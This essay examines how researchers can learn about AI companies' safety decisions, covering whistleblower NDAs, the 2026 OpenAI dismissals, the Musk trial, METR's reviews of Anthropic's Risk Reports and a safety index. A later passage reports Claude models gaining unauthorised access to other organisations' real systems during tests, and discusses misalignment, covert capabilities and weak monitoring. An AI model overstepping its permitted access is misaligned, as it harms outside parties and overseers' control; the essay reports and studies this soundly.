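When employees join, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that bars them from revealing confidential facts such as test results, launch dates and computing budgets, usually even after they leave. Under the NDA alone, a former employee can call a release reckless but can't give the confidential evidence. A non-disparagement agreement, which companies tend to present when an employee leaves, forbids that criticism too, even if it relies only on public facts.

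Companies do enforce these terms. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of public policy, wrote a book criticising the company, and Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that on stage in London she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

Staff who disclose information also risk losing money. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. An employee who resigns or is dismissed usually loses whatever has not vested. Most of OpenAI's staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without proving misconduct. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they may not want to hire a researcher with a reputation for leaking.

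A company can also look for the source of a leak. According to a February 2026 report listed by AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the information. An exact figure or phrase that helps readers check a story therefore also helps the company find its source.

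These pressures are strongest on the people with the best evidence. An employee who attended last week's release meeting has unvested shares and a current NDA, and is one of perhaps seven people who could be the source. Someone who left three years ago can talk much more freely but knows less about how the company makes decisions now.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In 2024 OpenAI was using both vested and unvested shares to discourage criticism. Departing employees had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. AIWI says this put about $2 million at risk, 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

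After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the obligation was mutual. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people, and only five had been publicly confirmed as released. The number of confirmed releases is probably a poor guide to how many people are still bound, because most have no reason to announce that they are free to criticise a former employer.

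Kokotajlo was still under an NDA, but he could describe OpenAI's culture. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered fit to publish. The anonymous former employee who described OpenAI's publication review to Transformer gave a similar account.

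In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked companies to accept four principles:

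1. They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns openly, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

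The fourth would change the most, since it would let an employee break an NDA as a last resort. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI did not give their names.

Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, complained that the group called the company reckless but offered few details. Readers needed details to judge the charge, but the signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving any. Outsiders could not tell whether the letter was vague because of those agreements or because the signatories had nothing specific to report.

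OpenAI responded in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee. That summer, a group of senators asked the company whether it followed its own rules for suppliers, which require strict non-retaliation policies and safe channels for whistleblowers. The Office of Senator Schatz published the questions. In July, insiders also said that OpenAI's NDAs seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such disclosures, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy.

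Transformer found that OpenAI's whistleblowing policy offered few specific protections and that complaints go through the company's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint turned into a dispute. In late 2025, Anthropic was about to publish its own policy. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wanted to see whether Anthropic would also publish figures on how many people used its channels and what happened to their complaints, which OpenAI had not committed to doing. These figures would help a researcher more than the policy itself because they would show whether complaints lead to changes.

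The reforms after 2024 made it safer for former staff to criticise OpenAI but did much less for current staff, who were still bound by NDAs and could lose their jobs and unvested shares.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three posted an open letter about their firing. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's chief executive on releases.

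The fullest account of both sides is the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

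OpenAI said its investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The company had some reason for concern, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging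 an executive meeting room.

The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to outside evaluators can still break a rule about how to do it, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who have been causing it trouble. To find out whether OpenAI did this, an outsider would need the text of the policy, the findings of the investigation and, above all, evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who had done the same thing for reasons unrelated to safety. The disappearing messages are little help, because many people use them for ordinary privacy and they destroy evidence that could clear the sender as well as evidence of wrongdoing.

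The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. Someone studying the company would do well to ask the same questions, but members of Congress are more likely to get answers.

OpenAI had been in a similar dispute before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company fired in 2024, says human resources officially warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi relays Aschenbrenner's recollection that investigators then questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. Aschenbrenner said the company's stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that it fired him because of his complaints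 to the board. In both disputes the company, which alone had the full file, cited the handling of information, while the researchers cited their views.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible whoever is right about the facts. If a man whose job included talking to METR could be dismissed over how he did it, a cautious colleague will probably say less to the next evaluator.

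### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases of whistleblowing related to AI safety and published 22, six of them with named whistleblowers. Of those six, only Kokotajlo's concerns a frontier developer's preparations for more powerful AI. The others are about Facebook's products, safety at Tesla, a Microsoft image generator that could produce violent and sexual pictures, and two cases at Google, one over a censored search engine and one over AI ethics research.

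AIWI found that all six people had tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed in every case. These cases are limited evidence of what a would-be whistleblower can expect, because AIWI chose them from a longer list and people tend to remember disclosures that had results. Personal outcomes varied. Three of the six founded organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

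Journalists reported all sixteen anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Six are about OpenAI and five about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The anonymous and named cases aren't comparable, because the named cases are a selection from many years and one anonymous case can involve dozens of people. In one, more than 30 current and former xAI workers spoke about sexual images of children that the company's chatbot had produced. AIWI may be right to conclude that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing" public disclosure, but comparing these two groups can't establish it.

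Several of these cases concern testing and budgets. In April 2025 insiders disclosed that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that testers had worked on earlier versions than the ones it released. They recalled that in a previous six-month test period, dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. This is much better evidence than a complaint about culture, because the insiders compared testing before and after the cut and explained why the difference matters. Other sources reported that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025.

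Some claims can be checked against an outside record, so a reader doesn't have to rely on an unnamed worker. In the xAI case, the company filed no reports in 2024 with the American clearing house for child abuse material, while other AI companies filed about 67,000. Nobody keeps a similar public record of how many days a company spent testing a model.

AIWI compiled the cases from public sources and invited the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to comment. The collection is therefore more useful as an index of disclosures than as a judgment on who was right. AIWI's anonymous staff survey, developed with Coventry University, could help show how many employees had concerns and never went to a reporter, but AIWI does not appear to have published any results yet.

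Even asking about whistleblowing can provoke a company. Koch told Transformer that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems, although AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it, which is reasonable but prevents the company's own staff from learning from the episode.

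### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or to retaliate against them if they do. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true and can take it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

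The Act's definitions limit whom it protects and what they can disclose. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and probably most engineers and product managers. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. Transformer notes that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more widely and set lower thresholds for what they could disclose.

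Suppose a tester learns that managers have cut a three-week evaluation to four days. The tester has the kind of job that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover, but may not be able to connect the cut to a specific and substantial danger, because the missing tests are what would have revealed one. A breach of the company's safety framework is a more promising ground for a report, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But the frameworks leave a lot to the companies' judgment, and the cut doesn't breach a framework that never promised three weeks. Staff can therefore safely report less when their company's promises are vaguer.

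Other laws fill some of the gaps. The European Union protects people who report breaches of EU law, and American rules on financial misconduct may help an AI worker whose concern also affects investors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that such laws may not cover stranger risks, like unusually persuasive AI, if they define danger in conventional terms such as public health.

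### Resignation statements

People who resign over safety often publish their reasons. These statements get a lot of attention, but the two best-known from 2026 contain little about particular decisions.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he resigned in February. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that employees constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* also quotes his view that the world is in peril from interconnected crises, of which AI is only one. His remark about pressure deserves some weight because he had a senior safety job, but it could refer to a shortened test, a customer Anthropic should have refused, or the ordinary compromises of working at a large company. A researcher could use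 the remark to decide whom to interview, and would then have to ask when the pressure came and what Sharma set aside.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

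Coxon criticizes the companies' general direction. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Someone in his position could have seen much of the evidence for that claim about priorities, such as how urgently managers wanted the next training run. He was less likely to know how the companies decided on a release. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Legislators face a similar difficulty if they want to know what rule would have helped.

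Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, which is the reverse of the common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about what people there believe. Coxon's account is therefore first-hand testimony about private conversations, supported on its main point by a colleague who kept his job. If Coxon is right, researchers should be careful with on-the-record interviews even when an executive seems frank.

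Coxon also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but not of accuracy, and Kokotajlo's case provides the same kind of evidence. People have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs, and an employee who stays for the money may still describe a meeting correctly.

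### What reporters can do that academics usually can't

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. More than 150 of those interviews were with over 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, a much larger group than any academic study has interviewed from one company. Field and colleagues, who had good access by academic standards, interviewed eleven current and former staff of frontier developers across the industry.

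OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not cooperate with the book. The company had been more open in 2019, when it let Hao spend three days at its office for a profile in MIT Technology Review. The article was critical, and OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. Nader expected patience and tact to win access, but a company can withdraw access after reading what a visitor publishes. Hao still reached the staff, mostly without the company's help.

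Conducting many interviews does not prevent mistakes. In late 2025 the writer Andy Masley showed that Hao's book had greatly overstated how much water a planned data centre would use compared with a nearby Chilean town, apparently because of a unit error, and Hao acknowledged the mistake. Masley could find it because the figures were public, but no outside reader could discover that a source had misremembered who spoke first at a private OpenAI meeting.

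The 2026 investigations are narrower and deal more directly with the three kinds of safety decision. The New York Times' account of the warnings before the Hugging Face breach is about testing, and the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the dismissals is about the staff who oversee testing. Both newspapers published while Congress could still question the company, which meets Nader's democratic standard better than an anonymised study published three years later would.

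Reporters and academics make different promises to their sources. An academic normally needs an ethics board's approval, explains the study in advance and lets participants withdraw. The published paper hides who they are and often where they work. A reporter agrees terms for each conversation, such as whether the newspaper may quote the source and how it will describe them. The reporter and usually an editor know the source's name, and the story names the company. A source who regrets an on-the-record remark generally can't take it back. California's constitution protects journalists from being held in contempt for refusing to identify a source, while academics have much weaker legal protection.

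The two professions also check different things. An academic who studies beliefs can treat an interview as data and report what a participant said. Reporters who write about what executives did have to consider whether a claim is true, so they look for documents or a second witness and ask the company to respond. This makes journalism the better source on particular decisions. But academics explain how they found their participants. Field and colleagues, for example, reported how many people they invited and how many accepted. Readers of a newspaper story that cites two employees seldom learn how many others the reporter called or whether any of them disagreed.

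### Hearing mostly from people who objected

The Transformer article, whose author has worked with many whistleblowers, says they usually approach the media as a last resort. Almost all of them have first raised the problem informally, often more than once, and then tried an official channel. AIWI found the same order in its six named cases. Reporters therefore hear mainly about complaints that failed. A tester who asks for another week and gets it has little reason to contact a reporter, so a company that grants nine out of ten such requests could look from outside like one that grants none.

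Satisfied employees can be biased in the company's favor because they own shares in it. The company's communications staff are also happy to arrange interviews with them. Discounting everyone who left would give these approved accounts too much weight. People who leave over safety may also have been paying the closest attention.

Reporters have some ways to correct for this. They can look for people who disagreed with the source and who either still work at the company or left for ordinary reasons, such as a better job. Documents from the time help, because anger about a breach cannot have coloured a message written before it. Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's own side, as when a critic concedes that a test was thorough or a loyal manager admits that it was rushed. Reporters also need to ask when a source left, since someone who resigned before a company rewrote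 its safety framework can't say how the new one works.

Reporters routinely ask the company for comment, but its reply corrects a source's account less than it should. A spokesperson can deny in one sentence that a dismissal was about safety and decline to discuss the rest, citing confidentiality. The executives who wanted the tests to move fast would be best placed to correct the account of the Hugging Face warnings. They might remember a delay they approved, or a reason for thinking the existing monitoring was good enough, but they would probably need the company's permission to say so.

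## Court records, company disclosures and outside reviews

Courts and official inquiries can compel people to testify and hand over documents, including executives who would need permission to talk to a reporter. Companies also sometimes let outsiders they have chosen examine their files. This evidence depends less on an informant's goodwill than an interview does, but someone other than the researcher usually chooses the questions.

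### The Challenger record

The best model for working from such a record is a sociologist's study of the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

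After a presidential commission investigated the Challenger disaster, it looked as though managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist who had studied corporate misconduct, expected to find the same. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she explains how the engineering record changed her mind.

Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded their reasons for flying again. More damage followed on later flights, some of it worse. The engineers kept studying and explaining the damage and classing it as an acceptable risk, judging each new case by what they had accepted the last time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat as normal what it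 would once have taken as a warning.

Much of what looked to outsiders like rule-breaking was within NASA's rules. In 1985, for instance, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and a manager then waived it before each flight. NASA's procedures provided for waivers, and Vaughan concluded that the manager had used them as the rules allowed.

Vaughan could not have reached this conclusion from documents or testimony alone. The official investigations had left well over 100,000 pages in the National Archives, along with interview transcripts, and she also talked to participants herself. The engineering papers showed what people had believed in 1984, before anyone knew the outcome, whereas the witnesses testified with hindsight.

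However, other readers had already misread the papers. "Acceptable risk" looks damning in a memo about a part whose failure later killed seven people, and people who had worked at NASA had to explain that the agency used the phrase routinely about many parts of the shuttle. Nobody recorded the teleconference on the eve of the launch either, so although Thiokol's charts survive, testimony is the only evidence of how the 34 people on the call argued about them.

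Vaughan's finding doesn't excuse the managers, who overrode a direct warning, but it does mean that more honest managers might not have prevented the accident. Similarly, if an AI company's staff accepted slightly worse test results for each new model and properly recorded their reasons each time, a researcher searching the company's files for secret breaches of its safety framework could miss this more important change. To notice it, the researcher would need the reports and approvals for several models in a row. NASA's papers became available because a public agency had lost a crew in front of the whole country, and there is no comparable archive for an AI developer.

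### What the Musk trial revealed about 2023

A lawsuit has come closest to producing one. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Musk, Brockman, the board's chair Bret Taylor and the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever among the witnesses.

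In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and within days he was back in charge. Because the board was supposed to oversee safety, it matters here whether any lack of candour concerned the safety review of new models.

One of the two releases that came up in the testimony was the deployment of GPT-4 in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the red flags that led the board to act. Employees, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had also complained about Altman's management. The disputed release was therefore one of several grievances, and it is unclear from the testimony whether the board would have removed Altman over it alone.

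The other was GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo put this claim as a hypothetical to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit boards, who answered that a board could not accept such conduct. This was an opinion on how boards should behave. It doesn't confirm the claim, because Schizer had no knowledge of what happened at OpenAI.

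The executives testified mostly about honesty in general. In a recorded deposition, Murati said she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had sometimes deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had gathered evidence of what he saw as a pattern of deception. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year before the board acted.

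Altman, by contrast, called his removal an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and said the board offered almost no justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). He and Sutskever disagree about whether he was deceptive, but his complaint that he received no proper explanation could be true either way, since directors can spend a year collecting reasons and then tell the person they are firing very little.

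Questions put to witnesses under oath could still be vague. Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so, then changed his answer to a plain yes. The exchange may have helped a jury judge his manner, but the question has the same fault as asking an employee whether the company takes safety seriously. A researcher would instead have asked who told Altman that GPT-4 Turbo could skip the review, on what day, and whether the message still exists.

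### What litigation leaves out

Molo would have asked that only if the answer would help his client. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable mission. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, and he wanted the company's for-profit conversion reversed and Altman and Brockman removed. Safety reviews were relevant to the mission and to Altman's credibility, but a verdict on those claims could not establish whether a particular model had been tested well enough.

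Each side also chose which parts of the evidence to show. Musk's lawyers used Murati's testimony against Altman. At the end of its case, OpenAI played recorded depositions from Murati and from Tasha McCauley, who was on the board in 2023, to show that the company's leaders had believed they needed enormous outside investment. The American Bazaar (2026) reports this and the cross-examination of Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI witness who acknowledged that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million. Murati could have been telling the truth in all of her testimony, but someone who read only the parts one side used would get a very different idea of what she thought of the company than someone who read only the other side's.

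Trial testimony has an advantage over a newspaper's anonymous source because the other side can question the witness in public. OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified about safety, to concede that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was better than that of Musk's xAI. Resignation letters rarely include such concessions, but Campbell's has limited value because she was not an insider at xAI.

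Most people will know the trial through news reports, which can get basic facts wrong. Khaleej Times reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" among executives, while Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos to Musk. Khaleej Times is probably right, since the remark fits her complaint about Altman's contradictory statements. Anyone relying on the remark would still need to read the deposition, including the question she was answering.

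The lawsuit named the company and the people involved, but it made the 2023 decisions public two and a half years later, when GPT-4 Turbo was long out of date. Litigation is therefore much more useful for learning how a company's leaders treated each other than for influencing a release.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside reviews can be faster. METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose dealings with OpenAI staff figured in the October dismissals, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

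The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long argument, made up of eight claims, about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed) and that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm. It also claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour and remain undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the model family being assessed.

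Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is an uncomfortable reason for a company to rely on when its business is making models more capable. The current model's limits are little guide to what its successor can do, though a safeguard that works now may also work on that successor.

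They agreed with the report's conclusion but rejected the case for it, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. For anyone studying the company's decisions, their criticism is more useful than their agreement because it concerns the quality of the reasoning that Anthropic's leaders had in front of them.

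METR based this review, which it described as relatively lightweight, entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It could therefore examine the company's argument but could not watch anyone develop it or check it against other internal files. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the published report would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring.

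METR's access has varied a good deal. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal documents, received written answers and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), in March, it had the unredacted text, other materials and written answers, while the public version omitted five passages. For the October review, it had only the report. Readers who see that METR reviewed a report therefore need to check what material it had.

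A review can also change the document being reviewed. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its opinion on an earlier Risk Report's section about AI systems automating research. In the first, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The updated version addressed changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public text. A historian who had both versions and METR's appendix on the differences could see what an outsider objected to and how much the company changed in response, which a finished report doesn't show.

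### More access, less to publish

By November METR had much better access, though the public learned little of what it saw. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that might help other developers go faster.

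This reason is respectable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its research speed would help every competitor, including the least careful. But redacting such details can make a review based on deep access harder to check than one based on shallow access. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, for which METR had seen much less. In November METR at least listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

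One detail from the private version of Anthropic's August report did become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

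The public sentence was literally consistent with the estimate, but a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean that some distance remained, when by this indicator there was hardly any. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold is supposed to trigger a decision, so whoever worded the public report had some influence on whether outsiders would ask about that decision.

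### Who picks the reviewer, and who edits the review

Anthropic engaged METR for all this work. For the October review, it also had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic did neither, and that its feedback led to minor wording changes, clarifications and a methodological improvement but did not change the conclusions. The published criticism is harsh enough to make this believable. An unused veto can still matter, because reviewers who know about it may choose their words with it in mind before the company sees a draft.

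METR has worked under other restrictive terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Companies could leave silently, and METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims. The silent exit probably made it easier to get four rivals to join. But if a company with something to hide had left, the companies named in the report would have looked better than the full group that started.

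The newest terms are stronger. Five days before METR's October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. The company has given up the veto and can demand redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

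This is far more access than Gusterson had at Livermore or Souleles had in private equity. The six are second-party researchers, but they are in the building and the staff have permission to speak.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside.

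The charge about authority seems the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The social ties are harder to judge. They could soften a reviewer's language, yet METR publicly called a report by a friend's employer far from adequate, and people with no ties to the industry might not have known what to look for. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, with no equity in the company, but it is difficult to get much of both in such a small field. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Using several reviewers with different social ties would provide some protection, especially if Anthropic did not choose them all.

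Even a dependent reviewer can lead a company to discover incidents it had missed. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error made this untrue. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

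Preparing files for METR exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search before METR had reviewed anything. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since nobody outside the company would have known that its first count was wrong. A company that never has to assemble its records for an outsider may honestly report that it has found no further problems, even if it has missed some.

### Questionnaires and grades

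A questionnaire is an easier way to get information from a company, and it allows comparison between companies. The summer edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, surveyed the companies to fill gaps, and gave the results to seven outside experts, who assigned grades in six areas. The final scores are averages, and the individual experts' grades are confidential.

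| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey had the five highest scores. Perhaps companies with better practices are more willing to describe them. But answering also gives the experts more to credit, and engagement with the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. The effect is probably small at the top of the table, but answering could easily account for Z.ai's lead of one hundredth of a point over Alibaba Cloud.

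The survey had 34 questions, of which 16 were about whistleblowing policies, six about outside testing before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. The largest group was therefore about whistleblowing, the subject on which a company can answer by pointing to a written policy. Three questions are few for internal use, which outsiders know least about.

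Meta's case shows how far a policy can be from practice. The experts judged its whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but noted that the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A company could answer all sixteen survey questions truthfully without mentioning such conduct. Meta's conduct appeared in the index because the experts also had evidence from outside the survey. Researchers should likewise treat survey answers as evidence to check against other sources. The answers are most valuable as dated statements that somebody can later compare with a lawsuit, a leak or a former employee's account.

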